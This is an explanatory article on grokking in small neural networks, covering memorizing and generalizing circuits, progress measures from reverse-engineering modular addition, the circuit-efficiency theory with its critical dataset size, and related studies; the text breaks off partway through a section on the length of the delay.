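# Memorizing and generalizing circuits in explanations of grokking

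## Grokking and the two ways a network can fit its training data

Grokking is a delayed form of learning in neural networks. A network reaches about 100 percent accuracy on its training examples but keeps failing on examples it has never seen. After much more training, it begins to get the unseen examples right too, often suddenly.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, the training set, move closer to the right answers. Researchers hold back other examples as a test set and use them to check whether the network has learned something that holds beyond the training set. In grokking, a network that already gets every training example right but fails on unseen ones learns to succeed on those too, after more training on the same examples. This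 is surprising because such a network would seem to have nothing left to learn from its training set.

Researchers have proposed several explanations of grokking, including the difficulty of learning good internal representations, the size of the weights at the start of training, and random drift among equally good solutions. One family of explanations starts from the idea that the network contains both a mechanism that memorizes the training examples and one that implements the rule behind them. Two studies are central to this family. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineered small networks to find out what they compute and when the computation forms. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed a reason why the second mechanism eventually takes over from the first,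 and derived predictions from it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that grokking appears almost exclusively in small, self-contained tasks, though general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behavior.

### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on part of each table of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations, then tested them on the rest. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect within 1,000 weight updates. Accuracy on the other half improved very little until about 100,000 updates and did not reach the same level until close to 1,000,000.

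Two other findings by Power and colleagues shaped the later explanations. First, the delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. For one table of permutations, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries in training, each 1 percent cut in the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. Second, weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Weight decay is not strictly required, though. The division run had none, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalization can begin. On one of their more complicated formulas, the networks memorized the training data but did not generalize within the training time allowed, even with 95 percent of the table to learn from.

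### The task and the network

The main experiments in both central studies use addition modulo 113. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares modular addition to a clock face, where five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 113, counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 is 130 − 113, or 17.

The numbers from 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, which are all the possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues train on 30 percent of them, about 3,830 pairs, and test on the remaining 8,939 or so. Test accuracy therefore covers every unseen pair and has no sampling error. In their experiments, grokking occurred with 30 to 50 percent of the pairs in training. With 60 percent or more, the network generalized at once, and with 10 or 20 percent it had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

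The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. This encoding also makes the training pairs easy to memorize, and the delay in generalization depends on that. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) instead gave each number a random string of 14 binary digits, which makes the pairs harder to memorize. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without the delay.

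Both studies use a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but with only one layer. It reads the two numbers followed by an equals sign and works in four steps:

1. An embedding turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers.
2. Attention, split into four parallel parts called heads, brings information about the two inputs to the position of the equals sign.
3. A block of 512 simple units, or neurons, combines this information. Each unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on otherwise.
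4. A last set of weights turns the result into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The highest score is the network's answer.

These dimensions add up to roughly 226,000 weights, or about 60 for every training pair.

Training uses AdamW, a standard algorithm that calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights at once. The learning rate, which scales the adjustments, is 0.001, and weight decay is set to 1. Each update uses the whole training set, so an epoch, or one pass over the data, is a single update. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, training accuracy quickly reaches 100 percent, while test accuracy approaches 100 percent only after around 10,000 epochs. All five of their runs from different random starting points show the same delay. Varma and colleagues use the same dimensions and default settings, add a plus sign to the input, and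 vary the size of the training set and the strength of weight decay.

### Why training continues after perfect accuracy

Accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the highest score, but training uses a loss that depends on the probability the network gives that answer. The softmax function turns the 113 scores, or logits, into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of all 113 results. The cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, and the training loss is the average over the training set. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

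Suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the 112 wrong ones by the same amount. Then every row of the following table describes a network with 100 percent accuracy.

| Lead of the correct logit | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 4.63 |
| 5 | 57.0% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 20 | 99.99998% | 0.0000002 |

In the top row, the network gets every answer right but is barely more confident than a blind guess. Each row after the one with a lead of 5 doubles the logits of the row above it. These doublings change no answers, but the first cuts the loss by a factor of more than 100 and the second by a factor of more than 20,000. The last row is realistic, since the main network of Nanda and colleagues ended with a test loss of about 0.00000024.

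Varma and colleagues prove the general statement. The loss on one example equals

ln(1 + Σ exp(wrong logit − correct logit)),

where the sum runs over all wrong answers. With perfect accuracy every difference in the brackets is negative. Multiplying all logits by a number greater than 1 makes each difference more negative, so each exponential shrinks and the loss falls. It never reaches zero, which is why Nanda and colleagues object to the common description of grokking as learning that continues after zero loss.

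Prieto and colleagues observed this process in networks they trained without weight decay. Once training accuracy reached 100 percent, the updates aligned strongly with the direction that scales up the logits. Scaling doesn't change the network's answers, including those to unseen questions. The incentive to grow more confident therefore explains why the weights keep moving after memorization, but doesn't by itself explain why they would move toward a rule.

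Weight decay adds a second pressure. Larger logits normally require larger weights, and the usual measure of their overall size is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. (Two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5.) Varma and colleagues write the quantity that training minimizes as

total loss = cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²,

where the constant α sets the strength of weight decay. AdamW applies the pressure directly to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each update, before adding the adjustment that lowers the cross-entropy loss. Under this shrinkage alone a weight would halve in about 700 epochs, and after 10,000 epochs less than a twenty-thousandth of it would remain. A mechanism can persist through the plateau only if the cross-entropy loss keeps rebuilding its weights.

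Training settles where the benefit of more confident answers balances the penalty for larger weights. That balance can differ between two mechanisms that both answer every training example correctly, because one may need larger weights than the other to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues base their idea of circuit efficiency on this difference.

A flat training loss is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped changing. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a stretch of training fixed in advance. In all 20 runs, the training loss varied by less than 8 percent over this stretch and training accuracy stayed at 100 percent, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 percent. Their training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep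 moving, which they may not do under AdamW. The runs show that a network can learn a great deal at nearly constant loss, but not how much of this happens in the central experiments.

### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

A memorizing circuit is a mechanism inside the network that gives the right answers on the training examples but fails on unseen ones. A generalizing circuit implements the rule of the task, here addition modulo 113, so it also answers unseen examples correctly. Both can reach 100 percent accuracy and a low loss on the training set, so they can be impossible to tell apart from training performance alone.

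The simplest picture of memorization is a lookup table. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes an explicit one for this task. It stores the right answer for each of 3,830 training pairs, but an entry for 50 + 80 doesn't help it answer 50 + 81. For each of the other 8,939 pairs, it gives all 113 answers the same score. With ties broken at random, it gets one unseen pair in 113 right on average, or 0.9 percent.

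*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, proposes a sign of memorization based on how long it takes to describe a network's strategy. A lookup table needs an entry for each distinct training example, so its description lengthens in proportion to the number of examples, while the description of a strategy that tracks real structure does not. For modular addition, the rule can be very compact. Pearce and colleagues gave a small network the positions of the numbers 0 to 66 around a circle and trained the rest of it on addition modulo 67. The network reached perfect accuracy with five neurons and 20 adjustable weights, whereas a complete table would have 4,489 entries.

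The lookup table is only an analogy for how a trained network memorizes. Varma and colleagues state that they do not understand the memorizing algorithm, but they distinguish two versions of it, one of which gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. A circuit of that kind trained on 50 + 80 alone would also get 80 + 50 right, so it would generalize a little without containing any rule for addition. The growth of a table also doesn't establish how a real network's weights grow with the number of examples it memorizes, so that has to be measured.

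The word "circuit" is used loosely here. Varma and colleagues use it for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and for whole families of such mechanisms that carry out the same algorithm in different ways. Barez and colleagues set out a stricter usage, in which a circuit is a specific part of the network's computation, with identified components and the connections that carry information between them. Only the looser sense can be used for memorization, because nobody has traced the memorizing circuit component by component in these networks.

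A two-circuit account of grokking has to explain both what happens inside the network during the long plateau, when training accuracy is perfect but test accuracy is still poor, and why the generalizing circuit displaces a memorizing circuit that already fits the data.

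## Evidence from inside the network: memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights of a trained network how it adds modulo 113. The network uses trigonometry. It places the numbers around a circle, adds their angles, and scores each possible answer by how well its angle matches the total. Knowing this mechanism let them measure how much of it was present at each point in training.

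### The addition algorithm

A frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 56, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns to its angle, which leaves its position on the circle unchanged, so angles suit addition modulo 113.

The network carries out four steps:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies.
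2. Attention and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the last set of weights computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for a given c, fixed weights are enough for this step.
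4. The same weights add up the results over all the frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

With k = 14, for example, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is 38.2 degrees after subtracting a full turn. This is the angle of 17, the correct answer to 50 + 80 modulo 113.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the two angles match, so a single frequency would in principle pick out the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answers 9 and 25 both score 0.998. The main network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies. A wrong answer that scores well at one of them usually scores badly at another, as the following table shows for 50 + 80, with all five waves at equal weight.

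| Key frequency k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers, 33 and 1, are tied at 2.41 below the correct answer. The trained network gives the waves larger and somewhat unequal weights, which widens the lead.

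### Checks on the trained network

The structure is visible in the weights. Only six frequencies have appreciable size in the embedding, and later parts of the network use five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula that involves a single frequency. The cosine formula, with one fitted weight for each of the five key frequencies, explains 95 percent of the variance in about 1.44 million logits.

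A good fit could still miss something the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation. They wrote the logits for all input pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, then set some of these waves to zero and measured the loss. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss substantially. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70 percent. In four other networks, trained from different random starting points, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

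The 70 percent drop in loss is small in absolute terms because the loss was already close to zero, but it shows that whatever lies outside the key frequencies slightly harms the finished network's answers to unseen pairs. Little of use therefore remains there by the end of training. If the network once relied mainly on a memorizing circuit, that circuit must have faded before then.

### Restricted and excluded loss

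Nanda and colleagues tracked that change by using the two kinds of deletion to define progress measures, quantities that change smoothly during training before behavior changes abruptly.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant are kept in the logits. It isolates the generalizing circuit by measuring what the network's loss would be if the cosines alone produced its answers.

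Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the five key frequencies are removed. It is meant to isolate memorization. Removing them should hardly affect a mechanism that stores individual training pairs, because there is no reason for it to depend on those particular frequencies, but a network that relies on the trigonometric rule should fail.

### The three phases

In the main run, these measures divide the training into three phases.

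During **memorization** (epochs 0 to 1,400), training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The network learns to answer the training pairs without yet using the key frequencies.

During **circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400), training loss and test loss both stay flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, so the network gradually relies less on memorization and more on the rule to answer the training pairs. The parameter norm falls smoothly.

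During **cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000), restricted loss keeps falling and excluded loss levels off. The parameter norm drops sharply, the weights concentrate on fewer frequencies, and test loss falls steeply and suddenly. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay is removing memorizing components that have become unnecessary.

The jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the generalizing circuit has formed. Both circuits add to the same logits, and on an unseen pair the memorizing circuit contributes only noise, which can outweigh the correct answer. In line with this, Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy during training, so the network already had a general solution before it removed the noise. The circuit's steady growth counts against the idea that the network drifts at random until it finds a general solution.

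The evidence is weaker on what drives the change. The falling parameter norm fits an explanation based on weight decay, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure, but a correlation between two curves in one run does not establish a cause.

The same phases appeared in the four other networks, each of which used a different set of three or four key frequencies. All five networks finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between them. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on a network without attention, trained to compose permutations of five objects. They again found the three phases, which partly overlapped, with test performance jumping during cleanup.

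Their network also learned its general solution in pieces. Around epoch 250 it learned a component that tracks only whether a permutation is even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible answers. The component that contributed most to choosing among the remaining answers appeared around epoch 50,000. A generalizing circuit can thus consist of parts that form at very different times.

### What the measures leave open

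Restricted and excluded loss depend on the key frequencies, which differ from run to run and are known only after training. Nanda and colleagues mention that one can avoid needing the key frequencies by computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. The resulting curves looked broadly similar. A researcher must still know beforehand that the network will use waves. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence that internal changes precede changes in behavior is retrospective in this way.

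The measures also don't predict when grokking will happen. They rise or fall smoothly beforehand, but Nanda and colleagues have no theory of the level at which test accuracy should jump.

The most serious gap for a two-circuit account concerns memorization, which this method treats as whatever remains outside the key frequencies. That remainder could include partly formed waves at other frequencies as well as stored training pairs. Excluded loss shows that the remainder can fit the training data early in training but not later. It doesn't locate any memorizing components or show that they form a separate mechanism.

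### Separating memorizing neurons from generalizing ones

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, addressed this gap by including training examples that the network could only memorize. They trained on half of the table for addition modulo 97 and replaced the labels of 35 percent of the training examples with random ones. The rule for addition cannot produce these wrong labels, so accuracy on the mislabeled examples measures memorization, while accuracy on the test set measures generalization.

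Their main network is simpler than a transformer, with a single layer of 500 neurons between input and output. They scored each neuron by how periodic its weights are. If u₁, u₂, … are the strengths of the different waves in a set of weights, the score is

Σu⁴ / (Σu²)².

It equals 1 when one wave accounts for everything and 1/97 when all 97 components are equally strong. Each neuron's score is the average over its weights from the first input, from the second input, and to the outputs.

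Without weight decay or any similar pressure, the network reached close to 100 percent on the test set and on the training set, wrong labels included. The scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time:

- When they started with the least periodic neurons, accuracy on the mislabeled examples fell, while accuracy on the test set and on the correctly labeled examples stayed high.
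- When they started with the most periodic neurons, test accuracy fell, while the network kept giving the wrong labels it had memorized.

Each mechanism can be damaged while the other keeps working, which is stronger evidence for two mechanisms than excluded loss can provide. The logits also show both mechanisms acting on the same input. For a mislabeled example, they peak at both the true answer and the false label, and the higher peak determines the output.

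High weight decay left almost no low-scoring neurons. Test accuracy was 100 percent, while training accuracy settled near 65 percent because the network gave the true answers to the mislabeled examples. The network first grokked and then unlearned the false labels, which caused a sudden fall in training accuracy. Batch normalization, a layer that rescales the neurons' outputs, could have a similar effect on behavior, but it weakened the memorizing neurons without eliminating them.

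In the runs without weight decay, test accuracy was nearly perfect even though memorizing neurons survived, so a network can generalize without cleaning them up. The generalizing neurons only need to outweigh the memorizing ones on unseen examples. Cleanup may be how the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues reached that point.

The experiment is a limited model of ordinary grokking because the false labels continue to favor memorization during training, whereas clean data do not. The split between neurons is also imperfect, because in networks with little or no weight decay the low-scoring neurons also cancel stray terms in the periodic neurons' calculation. Doshi and colleagues report that stronger weight decay made the embedding more periodic and favored generalization in one-layer transformers, but they did not repeat the pruning on those models.

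### Revisions of the addition algorithm

Later researchers have disputed how the network combines its two inputs in step 2 of the algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues presented this step as a special case of a method for any finite group, including groups of permutations, that multiplies matrices instead of adding angles. Other researchers then found networks that seemed to work differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) review this dispute in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Some networks average the two inputs' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles, and a later analysis rejected the matrix account for permutations.

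McCracken and colleagues argue that the competing descriptions of modular addition are versions of one scheme. A typical first-layer neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, at the same frequency, and is active only when its input is positive. They prove that such a neuron responds to a group of candidate answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle and include the right one. Neurons at other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

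Their analysis also explains why so few frequencies are enough. The number needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113 and equally weighted waves, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other answer.

The revision leaves most of the evidence about phases intact, because restricted and excluded loss act on the logits, which are still sums of cosines however the neurons compute them. But not all networks rely on a small set of key frequencies. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn essentially every available frequency. The main network of Doshi and colleagues is of this type, so removing a few key frequencies would not separate its memorizing and generalizing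 mechanisms, and scoring each neuron is a better way to tell them apart.

### Two-step factual questions

The best-studied case outside arithmetic is a question that links two facts, such as "What year was Barack's wife born?" The network has to identify his wife, Michelle, and then look up her birth year.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on artificial facts of this kind. In one run the network fit its training data after about 14,000 updates, and until then it had answered at most 9.2 percent of unseen combinations correctly. It got nearly all of these right after roughly 50 times as many updates. To see which internal states mattered, they replaced a state with the one produced by a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. When grokking began, the middle of the network already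 represented the intermediate person, but this representation had very little influence on the answer. Its influence grew as accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues concluded that the network at first mostly memorized the answers to whole questions, and that the second lookup formed during grokking.

They explained the outcome in terms of circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a stand-in for complexity. A memorizing circuit has to store every two-step answer as well as the basic facts. The generalizing circuit needs at most two copies of the basic facts, one for each lookup. As this predicts, the speed of generalization depended on the ratio of two-step to basic facts in training, not on the total amount of data.

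In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the path for answering two-step questions exists early, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining memorized facts to it. They used transformers that apply the same weights repeatedly at successive depths, and held back 2,000 of 40,000 facts, which appeared in training on their own but never in a two-step question. On questions built from the other facts, networks followed the same path through the intermediate person whether or not they had grokked. When He and colleagues added training questions that used each held-back fact as the first step and as the second, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 updates, compared with about a million without them.

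When the extra questions used the held-back facts only in the second position, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the network did not reach its answers through the intermediate person. It later failed to combine new facts with old ones. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a particular generalizing circuit has formed.

The two studies conflict less directly than their conclusions suggest, because they used different networks and different tests. Wang and colleagues tested new combinations of facts that had each already appeared in two-step questions, while the late gains in He and colleagues' runs were on facts that had not. He and colleagues also identified the path by decoding which person an internal state represents. Wang and colleagues found that a network could represent this person with almost no effect on the answer, so decoding alone cannot show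 that a network already uses the path before it groks. If He and colleagues are right, though, the late change in these networks extends an existing mechanism to more facts, and the explanation that a new circuit displaces an old one fits modular addition better than factual recall.

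## Theoretical arguments: why the generalizing circuit should win

Training accuracy doesn't distinguish the memorizing circuit from the generalizing circuit, so something else has to favor the generalizing one. According to most theories of the switch, when there is enough training data, the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing circuit to reach the same loss, so weight decay pushes the network toward it.

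### The crossing argument

Nanda and colleagues gave an informal version of this argument in an appendix of speculations. Like a lookup table, a memorizing solution becomes more complex as the training set grows, while the rule does not. If memorization is simpler for a very small training set, there must be a size beyond which the rule is simpler. Weight decay favors the simpler solution because, at a fixed training loss, that solution has smaller weights.

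This explains why a network with enough data would end up with the rule, but not why it would memorize first. Nanda and colleagues therefore added that the rule must be harder to reach. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) similarly proposes that grokking occurs when training ultimately favors patterns that generalize well, but the network learns them more slowly than patterns that generalize poorly.

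Davies and colleagues built a model in which each pattern's accuracy on the training data rises along an S-shaped curve, while its success rate on unseen examples is fixed. If two patterns both come to fit all the training data, but one always fails on unseen examples and the other always succeeds, the model averages them, so test accuracy is 50 percent. To get 100 percent, they designate the generalizing pattern as preferred, so that it alone determines the answers. They attribute this preference to inductive bias, a network's built-in tendency toward some solutions over others, but do not derive it.

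### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues replaced the unspecified preference with something measurable. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. Their explanation of grokking has three ingredients:

1. The task allows both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, each of which performs well on the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
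3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

The memorizing circuit forms first and brings training accuracy to 100 percent. As the generalizing circuit grows, it supplies part of the logits on the training examples, so the memorizing circuit can shrink without lowering the model's confidence. This shift reduces the parameter norm and therefore the total loss.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of the sudden jump in test accuracy also relies on the absence of partially generalizing circuits with intermediate speed and efficiency. If the network could learn such circuits, test accuracy might climb gradually instead. The researchers expect a wide spread of speeds and efficiencies in more realistic settings such as language modeling, where spelling, grammar and arithmetic all contribute to performance.

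### The critical dataset size

To explain why the generalizing circuit should be more efficient, Varma and colleagues consider adding one example to the training set. The network trained on the larger set should not be more efficient than the one trained on the smaller set. If it were, it would also have been the better solution for the smaller set, with a similar loss and a lower norm. Efficiency can therefore only stay the same or fall as the training set grows.

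If a network already answers a new training example correctly, it does not need to change. Otherwise, it needs additional norm to fit the example. A generalizing circuit always answers the new example correctly and a memorizing circuit almost never does, so only the memorizing circuit should lose efficiency as examples are added.

Varma and colleagues assume that memorization is more efficient when there are only a few examples. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. If, for illustration, the rule needed a squared norm of 900 to produce logits of a certain size, and each memorized example added 1 to the squared norm, the critical size would be 900 examples. With 3,830 examples, memorization would need a norm of about 62, compared with 30 for the rule. Some tasks may have too few possible inputs for the training set ever to reach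 the critical size.

Several predictions follow:

- A network trained on far more examples than the critical number should grok.
- A grokked network that continues training on fewer examples than the critical number should return to memorization and poor test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. The loss of accuracy should set in sharply around the critical size. It should occur even if the new training set contains no new examples, unlike typical cases in which a network forgets an old task while learning another.
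- A network trained on about the critical number of examples might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Its test accuracy would then rise late but stop at a middling level, which they call semi-grokking. The theory permits this outcome but does not require it.
- The strength of weight decay should not change the critical size or the final accuracy after ungrokking. Stronger weight decay raises the price of both circuits' norms by the same factor, so the cheaper one stays cheaper. It can still change how long the switch takes.

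The last prediction holds only if the same circuit needs the smaller parameter norm at every logit size, because weaker weight decay allows larger logits. It also seems to conflict with a result from Nanda and colleagues, who trained networks on addition modulo 53 with 30 percent of the pairs, or about 840 examples. The networks generalized with a weight decay of 5 but never with a weight decay of 1. Nanda and colleagues suspected that so small a table can be memorized with a small parameter norm, so that only stronger weight decay favors the rule. Under the efficiency theory, the weaker setting should favor the same circuit and only take longer. A run that ends before the network generalizes is consistent with both explanations.

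### A toy model with two lookup tables

Varma and colleagues used a small simulation to check that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking. Two fixed lookup tables represent the circuits. For a training example, both tables assign a logit of 1 to the right answer and 0 to the other 112. For an unseen example, the generalizing table still assigns the 1 to the right answer, but the memorizing table assigns it to a wrong one.

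Training adjusts only two weights, w_G for the generalizing table and w_M for the memorizing one, which set how much each table contributes. The right answer to a training example gets a logit of w_G + w_M. On an unseen example, the right answer gets w_G and a wrong answer gets w_M, so the model answers correctly only when w_G is larger than w_M.

Each table also has a norm P, its assumed parameter norm when its weight is 1, and a lower P means higher efficiency. Varma and colleagues made each weight the product of two factors to control the speed of learning, because the gradient on one factor is proportional to the other. The first factor starts at zero for both tables. In the main run, the second starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing table, so the first update moves the memorizing table's first factor 200 times as far.

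| Run | P, generalizing | P, memorizing | Starting factor, generalizing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Grokking: w_G grows noticeably only by step 2,500, then replaces w_M as the total norm falls |
| Generalizing circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | w_G never grows and test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss, without a delay |

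The simulation supports the logic of the explanation, but it is not evidence that real networks contain these ingredients, because Varma and colleagues built each one in by hand.

### Mixture or winner-takes-all

The toy model also allows an exact answer to whether the less efficient circuit should disappear or only weaken. Varma and colleagues assume that multiplying all of a circuit's parameters by c multiplies its output by c^κ. A circuit with weight w then has a norm of w^(1/κ) × P, and the total loss with ordinary weight decay is

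cross-entropy loss + (α/2) Σ w^(2/κ) P²,

where the sum runs over the circuits. Their Theorem D.4 assumes that all circuits give identical logits on the training set. The cross-entropy loss then depends only on the sum of the weights, and the remaining problem is to divide that sum among the circuits as cheaply as possible.

If κ is below 2, the exponent 2/κ is above 1, and each further increase in a circuit's weight costs more than the last. The cheapest division therefore gives every circuit a share, with

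w proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

For the value κ = 1.2 used in the simulation, the exponent is −2.4/0.8, or −3, so circuits with norms of 1 and 2 get weights in the ratio 8 to 1. At this ratio, a small increase in either weight raises the weight decay penalty by the same amount. That amount is proportional to P² × w^(2/3), which is 1 × 4 for the efficient circuit and 4 × 1 for the other. The strength of weight decay, α, cancels out of the ratio, as the theory predicts.

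If κ is 2 or more, further increases in a circuit's weight add no more to the parameter-norm penalty than earlier increases of the same size. The solution with the lowest penalty then has all the weight on the most efficient circuit and none on any less efficient one.

Varma and colleagues leave open which case applies to real networks, but their scaling assumption suggests the winner-takes-all case. The assumption comes from a simple network without constant offsets, in which κ is the number of layers, so any such network with two or more layers falls in that case. None has κ = 1.2, because the number of layers must be whole. Transformers do not follow this scaling exactly, but they also pass their inputs through several sets of weights in sequence. The toy model therefore does not by itself explain mixtures of the two circuits, although Varma and colleagues use the case of κ below 2 to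 interpret the mixtures they observed.

Mixtures could still arise if the theorem's main assumption fails. For example, the memorizing circuit might give especially large logits on the training examples where the generalizing circuit's margin is small. Keeping some of the memorizing circuit would then reduce the loss in a way that strengthening the generalizing circuit would not. The formula also penalizes each circuit's norm separately, whereas circuits in a real network may share weights.

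### Why the rule is slow to learn

The efficiency argument concerns which circuit should be stronger when training settles. It does not explain why the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because the parts of the generalizing circuit depend on each other. Waves in the embedding are of little use until the neurons combine them, and the combined waves are of little use until the last set of weights uses them to produce the output. While all the parts are rough, improving any one of them barely lowers the loss, so the gradients are small. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, and the circuit forms faster and faster. Nanda and colleagues think the random starting weights most likely already contain weak fragments of the circuit, which training then amplifies.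 This fits Varma and colleagues' remark that the key frequencies are typically the strongest ones at the start of training.

The toy model's formula also implies that, for κ above 2, strengthening a new circuit increases the weight penalty fastest when the circuit is weakest. A very weak generalizing circuit then adds more to the penalty than it takes off the cross-entropy loss, even if the complete circuit would have a smaller penalty than memorization. Depth may therefore favor a single circuit but also make it harder for that circuit to start forming.

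### Movement toward smaller weights

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, describes the switch without dividing the network into circuits. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data perfectly. Musat proves that, after memorization, training moves among these settings in the direction that reduces the parameter norm fastest. Weight decay drives this movement, while the loss only keeps the network close to a perfect fit. Musat credits Boursier and colleagues with a very similar proof from the same period.

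The smallest example is a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single fact, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add to 2 fit this fact. Starting from −1 and 1, the weights reach roughly 0 and 2 in about ten steps, so the model would predict 6 for 5 + 3. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to about 1 and 1, which gives ordinary addition and lowers the squared norm from 4 to 2.

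Musat also simulated this movement for addition modulo 37, using 70 percent of the distinct pairs for training. The simulation kept the training loss at exactly zero by recalculating the output weights at each step. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, while the embedding formed circles.

These results compete with the two-circuit picture in one respect. In the two-weight model, the same weights carry first the wrong solution and then the right one, so delayed generalization does not require two separate mechanisms. But the theories complement each other in explaining why the rule wins. Moving toward a lower norm leads to the rule only if the rule has a low norm, and the argument about dataset size gives a reason to expect that it does. Musat's approach can also accommodate ungrokking, because removing training examples enlarges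 the set of perfect fits and may add one with a lower norm than the rule.

The proof covers squared-error loss in the limit of very weak weight decay, whereas the two central studies used cross-entropy loss and usually much stronger weight decay.

### The length of the delay

If falling weights drive the switch, their rate of decline should set its timing. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already derived a grokking time inversely proportional to weight decay in *Omnigrok* (2022). Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, add the distance that the norm has to fall:

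delay ∝ (1/ηλ) × ln(V_mem / V_post).

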